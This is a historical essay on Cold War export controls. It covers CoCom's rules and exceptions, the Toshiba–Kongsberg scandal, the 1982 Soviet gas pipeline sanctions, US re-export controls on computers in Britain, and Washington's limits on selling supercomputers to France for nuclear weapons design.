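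The veto over new controls restrained the United States in CoCom, but it did not always protect allies from American pressure elsewhere. In 1962, the United States wanted to stop its allies from selling the Soviet bloc large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany, over which the United States had the most political leverage, gave in to American pressure and forced several of its companies to cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

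Small countries also found it hard to use their votes well. The larger members had their own technical experts, while smaller ones often relied on advisers from industry, so other members suspected that companies were using CoCom to learn about their competitors' deals. Most governments put less effort than Washington into working out which controls made sense, so they mainly reacted to American proposals.

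A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and sell despite an objection. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years, though governments settled many awkward cases privately before they reached CoCom. In 1973, Britain wanted to sell Rolls-Royce Spey aircraft engines to China. In a memo titled *Proposed UK Sale of Spey 202 Engine to PRC*, the White House aide Sonnenfeldt wrote that the British had already decided to go ahead whatever CoCom said and had asked the Americans to keep any opposition low-key. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and he told the British ambassador that the United States also wanted to strengthen China. Because the White House privately supported the sale, the case doesn't show what an ally could do against serious opposition.

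None of these options helped an ally that needed a licence from Washington. Under American law, the US government kept control over American goods after they were sold abroad. A French company that wanted to resell an American product it had bought under licence had to apply to the US Commerce Department for another licence, as if it were an American company. Of the 17 countries that eventually belonged to CoCom, only the United States had such re-export controls, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The American control list was also longer than CoCom's, so the United States could refuse a sale that CoCom would have allowed.

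Allied officials complained about American re-export controls more than about CoCom itself. The West Germans said that Washington could refuse re-export licences for political reasons that made little sense abroad. They pointed to President Carter's decision in July 1978 to stop the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and to his reversal the following April. French officials thought that Washington could use licences to delay French exports and give American companies an advantage. The National Academies found foreign businesses and officials hostile to re-export controls in every country their panel visited, even though companies often ignored the controls and the burden was fairly light. They were angry because the controls suggested that Washington did not trust allied governments to enforce rules they had all agreed on.

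Dependence on American supplies could also affect how an ally behaved inside CoCom. In 1973, the West German company Kraftwerk Union settled the economic terms of a $600 million deal to build a nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975. West Germany had a good argument for the deal, since the Soviet Union already had nuclear power technology. But West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared that Washington might cut off the supply. It abandoned the project in March 1976. The official reason was a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin, and German officials disagreed about whether CoCom had ever approved the deal. American pressure is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

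CoCom had no role when Washington refused to supply an ally for the ally's own use, because its rules covered exports to communist countries. Washington alone decided on France's request for large American computers in the 1960s, and France could not have blocked the refusal even if every other CoCom member had taken its side.

### How the bargain changed

In CoCom's early years, the United States could use aid to put pressure on Western Europe. It gave the region almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, when Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but the president could make an exception if ending aid would clearly harm American security.

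No ally ever lost its aid under the Act. The president could cite a CoCom exception for a sale as grounds for continuing aid, so consenting to exceptions in Paris gave American officials a way to avoid carrying out the threat to cut it off. The government also published an annual report listing the countries involved, the goods and their value, which may have deterred some sales. OTA could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether American officials had wanted to avoid a fight with their allies.

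The allies won their largest concession in 1954. By one estimate that OTA reproduces, the Korean War had pushed the industrial embargo list from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. After the fighting ended, European governments pressed for a list limited to goods of clear strategic value. Between March and August 1954, the list shrank from 265 items to 170. Item counts are a crude measure, because one entry may cover a single chemical and another a whole class of machines, but the embargo clearly became much narrower.

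The controls on China took longer to change. During the Korean War, members set up a separate body, ChinCom, to apply stricter controls to China and North Korea than to the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry describe these controls as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for long-term competition with the Soviet Union. After the war, the allies saw less and less sense in the difference, since the Soviet Union could buy goods that China could not and pass them on. In May 1957, Britain announced that it would treat the two countries alike. Most other members followed, and ChinCom stopped working as a separate body. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until the early 1970s, but it could not keep a common embargo going once an important ally had left it.

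By the 1970s, members were using exceptions to export goods on the control list. The value of the exceptions they approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up most of that value, and American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many models.

| Year | Requests | From American exporters | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
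| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

The remaining requests were withdrawn or still pending. American exporters made about four in ten of the requests and received almost none of the rejections. An innocent explanation is that Washington had the strictest national rules and would have weeded out doubtful cases before they reached Paris. Still, it looked to the allies as if the United States was getting most of the exceptions while lecturing them about security.

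Delays made the suspicion worse. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States held up more cases than other members, and for longer. Some American officials did not know about CoCom's deadlines. A European company waiting for an answer could easily conclude that Washington was protecting a competitor. The National Academies looked for evidence that the United States was manipulating exceptions for commercial advantage and found none, but an ally could still lose a sale because of a slow answer, whatever the reason for the delay.

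Allied complaints had some effect in Washington. Johnson's *Study of the COCOM System* (1973), a memo to Nixon from the chairman of an interagency committee, reported that all the agencies agreed that friction with the allies threatened CoCom's future. The State and Commerce Departments wanted to review every item and keep the list as short as security allowed. The Defense Department replied that Washington had just cut the list sharply and that concessions did not satisfy the allies. Around this time, Nixon decided to let more powerful computers qualify for an easier export procedure, raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million bits per second, according to the State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*. This helped the allies, but American computer makers also wanted to sell more to the East.

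After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop approving exceptions for embargoed goods going there, and in 1982 CoCom held its first meeting of ministers in 25 years. The allies tightened enforcement and accepted controls on more machine tools, software and chipmaking equipment. In return, they won a compromise that removed less powerful computers from the list after a ten-year argument. They were much less willing to use CoCom for political sanctions. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, they resisted an American proposal to add oil and gas equipment to the list. Washington's separate attempt to stop European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline caused a far worse dispute in 1982.

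### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most famous violation of CoCom's rules took place between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines for making submarine propellers. The Japanese trading house Itochu helped arrange the sale, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computer controls. The machines ended up at a shipyard in Leningrad.

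The companies got the exports past their own governments by misdescribing the equipment. The Japanese trade ministry recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not control, and the Norwegian trade ministry listed Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. Galeev and Sastry add that the suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at the Soviet site. Most smugglers sent goods through a third country, but these companies shipped directly to the Soviet Union.

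France's poor enforcement of CoCom's rules made Japanese companies feel foolish for obeying them. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment. Norwegian police later found that the French company Forest-Liné had sold the Soviet Union tens of millions of dollars' worth of advanced milling machines. The French government defended the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom "did not work very well".

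A former employee of a Japanese trading company reported the Toshiba sale to CoCom in late 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the company's denials. The sale became a scandal in 1987, after US intelligence analysts noticed how advanced the propellers on Soviet submarines had become. In the American view, the machines had made the submarines quieter and much harder for NATO to track. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

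The law that Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred its parent company, Toshiba, from US government contracts for the same period. Kongsberg and its trading subsidiary received similar penalties. Americans could still buy other Toshiba products, such as televisions and laptops, so the law was narrower than the full ban on Toshiba products that Galeev and Sastry describe.

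The threat of harsher penalties was enough to change policy in Japan and Norway. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in July 1987. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export control law before the end of 1987.

The United States imposed nothing comparable over the French sales. Galeev and Sastry call Toshiba–Kongsberg the only evasion case that led to a strong American response, and attribute this partly to how brazen the sale was and partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition. Toshiba was also an easier target because it had a large American market to lose. CoCom had agreed on the rule that Toshiba broke, but Congress chose the punishment, and the other members had no say in how severe it was or whether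 other violators would be treated the same way.

### Why the allies complied

One explanation is American coercion. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, whose 1968 book *Western Economic Warfare* supplied OTA's aid figures, stressed how much Western Europe needed American money when CoCom began. OTA also concluded that American economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. Japan, which depended on the United States for its recovery and defence, followed American policy well into the 1960s.

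The timing only partly fits this explanation. The allies got their biggest cut in the export control list in 1954, when American aid to Western Europe was still worth more than the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By the 1970s, aid had long ceased to be a source of pressure, but the allies stayed in CoCom.

The National Academies gave more weight to the allies' shared interest. They found that no ally seriously disputed that Soviet access to the best Western dual-use technology was a military threat, though the allies constantly disagreed about how much to control. Membership had other uses too. West German officials thought CoCom made Japan more careful about what it sold to Eastern Europe, and a Japanese government under pressure to sell ships or aircraft to China or the Soviet Union could blame CoCom's list for its refusal.

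Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) emphasizes American leadership more. It argues that the allies would support a narrow embargo on goods of real military value if Washington justified the controls and held its own exporters to the same standard. Cooperation suffered when the United States asked for many exceptions or used controls to express disapproval of Soviet policy. This explains the 1970s better than coercion does. It also implies that the allies had more influence than their formal powers suggest, because Washington needed them to enforce the rules and could not easily make them do it well.

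Coercion still mattered in some cases. West Germany gave in over steel pipe when Britain did not, and was probably thinking of its uranium supply when it dropped the Kaliningrad plant. Shared interest can explain why countries stayed in CoCom for decades, but allies sometimes gave in on deals they badly wanted because they depended on the United States.

### Calls for a new CoCom

CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members share a list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each country licenses its own exports and none can veto another's sale. The arrangement has no target country, and China is not a member. Russia has obstructed updates to the list, so the United States has turned to its own controls and to separate deals with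 a few allies.

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have proposed a replacement for CoCom, "CoCom's daughter". They argue that the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that technologically advanced democracies can still coordinate controls. They say the new body should cover Russia, China and other authoritarian states, and could also deal with human rights abuses and insecure supply chains.

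Lind and Mastanduno think a formal organisation would be a mistake. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union and did at most 10% of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, yet they still quarrelled. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals their industries need. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. A formal organisation would force such countries to choose openly between their main ally and their main customer. If South Korea refused to join, Washington might punish it for selling to China. Lind and Mastanduno also expect that a body with wider aims, such as human rights, would find it harder to agree on anything.

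Supporters of a new CoCom can point to the drawbacks of the present system, some of which Lind and Mastanduno themselves describe. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, and a new body that worked the same way would avoid the delays that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra blamed for Chinese stockpiling. Galeev and Sastry are also cautious about what controls can achieve, but they think stronger multilateral institutions and better chip tracking would help. These arguments are mostly about keeping technology from China. An ally would also care about the security of its own supply, which a body with CoCom's powers would not improve.

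In 1987 the National Academies proposed a better bargain for the allies, a "community of common controls". Western countries would apply the same strict rules to exports outside the group, and the United States would greatly loosen its controls on trade within it. The allies would help protect American technology, and in return Washington would let them buy and resell it more freely. The plan required Washington to trust its partners' enforcement enough to give up some of its power to block such sales, which it never fully did in CoCom's time.

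## Whether a supplier can control goods after delivery

The United States claims that its export rules still apply to American goods and know-how after they leave the country. In 1982, West European governments defied this claim in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, and Washington gave way within five months. Britain objected to the same claim over American computers later in the decade but won much less, mainly because its companies needed to keep buying from American suppliers.

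### Four grounds for control

A government can try to control a foreign sale through the parts in the product, the seller's owner, the know-how behind the product, or a promise in a contract. The United States used all four in 1982. A turbine assembled in Scotland contained American parts if its rotors came from General Electric (GE). A compressor factory in France had an American owner. A French company made its own rotors from designs it paid GE to use. Companies that licensed American technology had often promised to obey US export rules when they resold it. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the Reagan administration relied on such promises to keep American components out of compressors that three European firms were selling to the Soviet Union.

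A promise is the easiest of these grounds to defend, because the foreign company accepted the restriction. But only a treaty can give one country legal authority inside another. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi (1983) pointed out in *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* that a private contract cannot do so.

Know-how is a weaker basis for control after delivery. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports of technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Government lawyers argued in court that a foreign company kept receiving an export as long as it held a licence to use the technology. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, replied that under the government's own regulations, an export of know-how occurs when someone sends or reveals it. On that reading, a French engineer who received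 GE's drawings years ago does not receive a new export each time the factory makes a rotor.

Other countries besides the United States apply their laws abroad. In *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems*, Small gives the example of West German competition law, which covers foreign conduct that has effects in Germany. But the sale of a Scottish turbine to the Soviet Union did not distort an American market. Washington objected to it on foreign policy grounds, and Britain had a different policy.

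### The pipeline embargo

The pipeline was to run about 3,000 miles from Siberia and triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe (Hardt and Gold, 1982, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*). European governments wanted to rely less on OPEC oil, and their factories needed the equipment orders during a recession. The Reagan administration thought its allies would become dependent on a supplier that could threaten to cut them off in a crisis. West Germany answered that it had an almost complete "safety net", including extra Dutch gas and new supplies from Norway.

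On 29 December 1981, about two weeks after Poland imposed martial law, Reagan announced that the United States would stop licensing oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. This prevented GE from shipping $175 million worth of rotors and other parts for the turbines that would pump gas along the pipeline. John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were building the turbines under licence from GE. Caterpillar, an American maker of pipelaying machines, also lost business. Its spokesman told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that a customer who couldn't buy from Caterpillar would buy from Komatsu, a Japanese company. Komatsu signed contracts for 900 of the machines.

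The December ban had two gaps. GE had already delivered some rotors to John Brown and Nuovo Pignone, and the state-owned French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them. In a March 1982 press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, the energy specialist Jonathan Stern said the technology was not particularly advanced. GE dominated because it was the only company that could make the rotors in large numbers, and Alsthom was only a small second source.

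Washington had a fairly good idea of what would happen if it closed these gaps. CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* predicted that sanctions on subsidiaries and licensees, if they worked, would stop the project from going ahead as planned, but that most European governments would react strongly. At that point, France was still saying it would not undercut the American sanctions, and Alsthom did not plan to invest in making more parts.

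The last attempt at a compromise came at the Versailles summit in early June 1982. The Americans left believing that the Europeans had agreed to stop lending to the Soviet Union at below-market rates, but European leaders' remarks afterwards convinced them that the allies would ignore the understanding. On 18 June, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, regardless of when they had received it. The Commerce Department estimated that this affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries. Many had signed their contracts with the Soviet Union before any pipeline sanctions existed.

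### European governments order their firms to deliver

Within days, the European Community's foreign ministers declared the extension illegal. In July, France and Italy said their companies must honour their contracts, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, said his country would stick to its agreements "and so will France and Britain". In early August, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order John Brown and three other companies to fulfil their contracts. It later gave the same order to two subsidiaries of American firms.

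Dresser France had the earliest delivery date. Its parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas, obeyed Washington and told it to stop work. On 23 August, the French government requisitioned the company's services under a 1959 law meant for national needs. Three days later, workers supervised by French police loaded the first three of its 21 compressors onto a ship at Le Havre. That afternoon, the Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving American exports.

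Other firms shipped their equipment over the next six weeks, and the United States penalised them in turn.

| Firm | American connection | Pipeline contract | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | Owned by Dresser Industries | 21 compressors | 26 August |
| Creusot-Loire (France) | Licence from Cooper Industries | Compressor stations | 26 August |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | GE licence | $700 million | Early September |
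| John Brown (Britain) | GE licence | 21 turbines, $104 million | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | GE licence | 47 turbines, DM 650 million | 5 October |

The first two penalties covered all American goods and technology. Reagan then limited them to oil and gas equipment, on the advice of four senior officials. Perlow says a full ban might have severely damaged John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrassed Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. The US commerce secretary estimated that even the narrower penalties would cost Dresser France, Creusot-Loire, John Brown and Nuovo Pignone between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and that American companies would lose about $600 million.

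A Dutch court also refused to apply the American rule. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French firm 2,400 strings of geophones (sensors used to search for oil and gas) for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor then said it could not deliver because it had to respect the embargo. The French firm sued, and on 17 September 1982 the District Court in The Hague held that the American rule did not excuse Sensor under Dutch law. A subsidiary therefore risked losing a lawsuit at home if it obeyed Washington and losing its American supplies if it disobeyed.

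### What Washington got in return

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced a "substantial agreement" under which the allies would limit credit to the Soviet Union and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. Three hours later, the French foreign ministry said that France was "not a party" to it. France had always said that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should drop them unconditionally, so it did not want to appear to have made concessions to get them lifted. White House officials were angry because they thought France had endorsed the agreement the previous week.

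Even setting aside the French denial, Washington got little. The European companies kept their equipment contracts. West Germany and France had already signed up for 25 years of gas, so they gave up little by pausing new purchases. Most members of the European Community had agreed in principle in January to seek higher minimum interest rates on credit to the Soviet Union, and the Americans thought they had won a similar promise at Versailles. It is hard to identify a concession that Washington could have won only by extending the sanctions in June.

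The sanctions did not clearly slow the pipeline either. The administration predicted a delay of up to two years, but the CIA expected harsh conditions in Siberia to delay construction by one to two years anyway, so late compressors would not have held it up. By September, Soviet officials were reporting that a Leningrad factory had assembled its first turbine of the size the pipeline needed. Soviet equipment would have cost much more, though, and in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* the CIA considered it the least likely choice. The agency thought Alsthom's 40 rotors were the most likely solution.

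The steel pipe embargo of the 1960s had already led to such a switch. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later thanked the American official George Ball for forcing the Soviet Union to build its own pipe factories, though the ambassador had an obvious motive to play down the embargo's damage.

### Why the allies prevailed

The Europeans had the contracts, the factories and part of the American equipment. Once GE's rotors were in Glasgow, Washington could punish John Brown for using them but could not physically stop a ship from sailing. The Europeans could turn to Alsthom for the remaining rotors. Alsthom's limited capacity mattered less than in an ordinary market because the French government was willing to order French companies to deliver.

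The allies also acted together, which they had failed to do over steel pipe. All four main supplier countries backed their companies, and their officials met in London in September to coordinate. No government had to worry that a neighbour would obey Washington and leave it to take the blame alone. Japan, outside this group, did less well. It objected to the effect of the new rules on a 1974 contract for oil and gas exploration off Sakhalin and said it would continue the exploration, but it expected a delay of at least a year.

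Finally, Washington needed its allies for other things. Hardt and Gold describe Americans who thought that the pipeline was inevitable and that further pressure would weaken the United States on other issues and perhaps even destroy the alliance. Thatcher, who was usually sympathetic to Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". Lord Taylor told the House of Lords that unemployment in Clydebank, where John Brown operated, was close to 20% (Hansard, 1982). British ministers also complained that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear the cost of sanctions. By October, NATO foreign ministers agreed they needed to settle the dispute quickly.

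Opposition within the United States also helped the allies' case. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that extending the controls abroad would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier, and some members of Congress tried to repeal the sanctions. GE, which supplied the crucial part, had no reason to want the June rule, because it harmed GE's customers without bringing GE any business.

The allies won quickly, with the longest penalties lasting less than three months, so they never had to find out how well they could manage without American supplies. If Washington had cut John Brown off from GE's parts and designs for several years, the company might have struggled to win new turbine orders, even though it had shipped its existing ones. The allies could fulfil contracts when they already had the technology, but they still depended on American suppliers for much of their future work.

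### American computers in Britain

That future dependence was greater in computing. An MP told Parliament in 1986 that nine of the ten largest computer companies in Britain were American subsidiaries (Hansard, 1986). The exception, ICL, was also subject to American rules. In 1982, the United States began requiring re-export licences for the computers ICL sold abroad. A minister later said that British officials had raised this with the Americans "as appropriate".

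A 1984 internal ICL memo complained of growing "technological imperialism" in the United States. According to the historians Krige and Daniels, who quote it in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), the memo suggested that Washington was using national security controls to preserve American companies' lead over their Western competitors. ICL was one of those competitors, so it had an interest in seeing the controls this way. Other British firms had similar suspicions. A director of Plasma Technology told the MP Paddy Ashdown that the company had lost a £1 million order from China because it could not get a British export licence, while an American-owned rival won the contract with the same equipment. This case alone doesn't prove that the controls were intended to favour American companies.

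American rules affected buyers as well as manufacturers. On 22 December 1983, IBM sent customers in Britain a letter that, according to Ashdown, required many of them to get US government permission before moving certain advanced computers, even within Britain. Ashdown told Parliament that a US Defense Department official had threatened a complete embargo on any country that refused to comply (Hansard, 1984). Such an embargo was probably never a realistic plan, since it would have caused chaos for an important ally. But a bank that needed IBM's software and spare parts still had good reason to apply for permission.

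British ministers repeatedly objected to the American controls. The trade minister, Paul Channon, told senior American officials that the controls were unacceptable and said they were contrary to generally accepted principles of international law. The defence ministry insisted that American rules had no force in British law. It could be firm because most of its own computers were British-made. The British ambassador, Oliver Wright, wrote to Congress to complain that its new export bill kept the extraterritorial powers in the 1979 Act.

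The British government did less than these statements suggest. When an MP asked in 1986 how often the Foreign Office had raised the computer controls with the State Department, the answer was "None", although the embassy kept in touch with American officials about such matters. According to Ashdown, the trade secretary had said that only British law applied in Britain but that companies should look after their own commercial interests. Each company therefore had to decide whether it could risk losing its American supplier.

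Ministers could also point to a lack of complaints. In June 1985, Channon said that the department had received several copies of the IBM letter but no reports of practical difficulties (Hansard, 1985). The requirement may have been a minor nuisance for most customers, but a company that depended on IBM might also have preferred to comply quietly, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that customers felt free to refuse.

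Systime, a computer maker in Leeds, built its business on equipment from Digital Equipment Corporation, an American company that was also its competitor. The MP Michael Meadowcroft told Parliament in February 1986 that the United States had fined Systime $400,000 for exporting computers from Britain to Pakistan, Iraq, South Africa and elsewhere without American permission. He said that the US Commerce Department now controlled Systime's sales, that American companies had almost stopped supplying it, and that Washington had just refused to let it fill a large order from West Germany. Its workforce had fallen from about 1,200 to 400.

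Meadowcroft accused DEC of a campaign to destroy Systime. The minister for information technology, Geoffrey Pattie, replied that he had seen no evidence of unlawful activity by DEC. He attributed Systime's troubles to a financial crisis during rapid expansion, made worse by a weak computer market. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company short of cash would struggle to survive a fine and an interruption in supplies. By then, Systime belonged to another American computer company, Control Data Corporation.

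Britain did win a limited restriction on American audits. According to Tech Monitor, the government told the US Commerce Department that the department could not audit British firms that used American parts. The government made an exception for firms that asked for an audit to keep a status that let them receive American shipments without a separate licence for each one.

The legal principle was the same as in the pipeline dispute, but the bargaining situation was different. Britain could not settle the matter by sending one ship. The burden fell on many companies a little at a time, so it never became a crisis for heads of government. Other European governments had no comparable reason to join in over a computer that a British bank wanted to move from London to Leeds. Most importantly, the companies would need more machines, repairs and software the following year, and a government order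 to ignore American rules could not make an American company supply them.

### Designing American parts out

A customer who expects a supplier to restrict goods after delivery can choose parts from somewhere else. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that extraterritorial controls encouraged foreign firms to "design out" American technology so that their products would fall outside US rules. It gives the example of satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

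The United States began to license commercial satellites as weapons in 1999. Foreign operators that bought American satellites, or European ones with certain American components, then had to worry about delays and where they could launch them. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites without the controlled parts. The controls gave customers a reason to switch even when the American product was technically better.

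There is less agreement about how much of the fall the controls caused. American manufacturers had an unusually good year in 1998, when they were building large groups of satellites for mobile phone services. Telecommunications companies cut their investment sharply after 2000, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors anyway. The industry sells a small number of expensive satellites each year, so a few orders can change market shares substantially. Given the timing and the European sales effort, the controls probably did some of the damage, but the two percentages alone cannot show whether they did most of it.

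Lost sales can also weaken the supplier's armed forces. In 1999, William Reinsch, a senior US Commerce Department official, warned that a second-class commercial satellite industry would mean a second-class military one, because the two increasingly used the same technology. An ally can reduce its dependence and make Washington more cautious about future controls by designing out American parts, but this takes years and requires a manufacturer that can supply replacements. European satellite makers could do this by the early 2000s, while most British computer users in the 1980s had no comparable alternative supplier.

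## What France did when refused American computers

In the mid-1960s, France wanted the world's fastest computers for designing nuclear weapons, and only American companies made them. When Washington refused, France accepted limits on how it used the machines it could get, kept asking for the rest, and funded its own computer industry, which never replaced IBM. Washington approved a weapons computer in 1976, mainly because it no longer opposed the French nuclear force.

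### Why a computer counted as nuclear help

The designers of a hydrogen bomb need to know how pressure, heat and radiation will move through it in the instant before it blows apart. They divide the weapon into many small cells and calculate the conditions in each one at each small time step. A faster computer lets them use smaller cells, compare more designs and rely on fewer test explosions. In 1964, the American companies Control Data Corporation (CDC) and IBM announced machines that suited this work, the CDC 6000 series and the largest models of the IBM System/360. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran both civil research and the weapons programme, was interested in them.

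The United States objected to French nuclear weapons mainly because they would be outside NATO's control. In December 1962, Britain agreed to assign its American-supplied Polaris missiles to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake. President de Gaulle turned down a similar offer the following month. According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), President Kennedy made all American assistance conditional in August 1963 on France integrating into NATO and having a nuclear policy compatible with the McMahon Act, the American law on atomic secrets.

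President Johnson's White House confirmed this policy in April 1964 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294). It prohibited American help with French warheads or with the missiles and aircraft to deliver them. The text doesn't mention computers, but it covers equipment sales and dealings between private companies, including through third parties. A sale fell under the ban if it was reasonably likely to help France by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs", or if it would identify the United States as a major supplier or collaborator.

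A large computer could easily fail both tests, because it might save French designers months of work and everybody would know it was American. American officials didn't have to show that France couldn't build its weapons without the machine.

### An agreement protected the uranium

Late in 1964, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk about two cases. France wanted 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 defence agreement with the United States, and it also wanted to buy two computers. Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the cases raised quite different questions.

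Rusk accepted that the uranium was marginal to the French programme and that a refusal would cause "only minor technical inconvenience". But a refusal could do serious political damage. The French would probably think the United States was going back on a firm commitment. Washington would also have had to make a formal determination that the French could read as a statement that France no longer contributed to the common defence. The request had been waiting since June, and Rusk urged quick approval.

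No such agreement covered the computers, so Rusk saw "no comparable political aspect". The main question was whether blocking the sales would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering in trade. Officials also had to consider whether selling the machines would make the United States look like a collaborator. Rusk called the matter complex and made no recommendation.

The agreement helped France because it gave the French a specific grievance and forced American officials to justify a refusal in terms that would offend an ally. The comparison is imperfect, because Rusk also thought the uranium mattered little and had reached no such conclusion about the computers. Washington might well have broken the agreement over something it considered really dangerous. Still, an ally with a signed agreement could at least make American officials explain why they were breaking it, rather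 than just hope for a favourable decision, as it had to with only a commercial order.

### What France accepted in 1966

Mounier-Kuhn dates the American refusal of an export licence to May 1965. Other accounts date the refusal of a CDC 6600 to May 1966, when it worsened the quarrel over de Gaulle's withdrawal of France from NATO's integrated command. Washington may have refused France more than once.

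In October 1966, the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, settled part of the dispute in an exchange of letters. The CEA could buy advanced American computers for its civil side but not for its weapons division. France had to give special assurances for advanced computers that American companies exported to France or assembled there. IBM had factories in France, so the arrangement could apply to computers that were not imported.

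The CEA's civil laboratories received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The CEA also ran the weapons division, so the arrangement depended on France keeping its bomb designers away from the civil machines. The US government could truthfully say that it had not sold a computer for French weapons, and France could continue its work on reactors and basic physics.

The embargo was also narrow. According to Mounier-Kuhn, France had 148 large computers of all makes in 1969, more than any other country except the United States. French banks, weather forecasters and aircraft designers could buy American computers, and American companies had a valuable market to protect. This helps to explain why both governments were willing to treat the weapons division separately from other French buyers. Because the embargo was narrow, very few French computer users had been refused an American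 machine, which would matter when the government asked them to buy French ones.

Washington relaxed the rules further under President Nixon, who wanted better relations with France and secretly began to help its missile programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* traces this change to Nixon's meetings with President Pompidou in February 1970. Officials argued for a year about missiles and computers before Nixon settled on a compromise. According to the Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), he loosened the limits so that France could import more powerful computers. Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told the State and Defense Departments that France would need to give assurances only for computers that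 could move more than 200 million bits of data per second internally. The ban on using the most powerful machines for weapons work remained.

### The order for a CDC 7600

CDC's 7600, which first reached customers in 1969, was several times faster than the 6600. In 1974, Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that Washington would look sympathetically on a request for one, and the Defense Department indicated there would be no problem. The CEA's weapons division ordered the computer through CDC's French affiliate.

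Kissinger had not changed the written rules. When CDC applied for a licence in July 1975, officials at State, Commerce and the energy research agency balked because their only guidance was NSAM 294 and the Fowler–Debré letters. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that both very explicitly denied France advanced computers for weapons design. Fowler had also cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose members promise not to encourage or take part in atmospheric nuclear tests. The two aides saw little basis for applying that promise to a computer sale. The obstacle was American policy, which the president could change.

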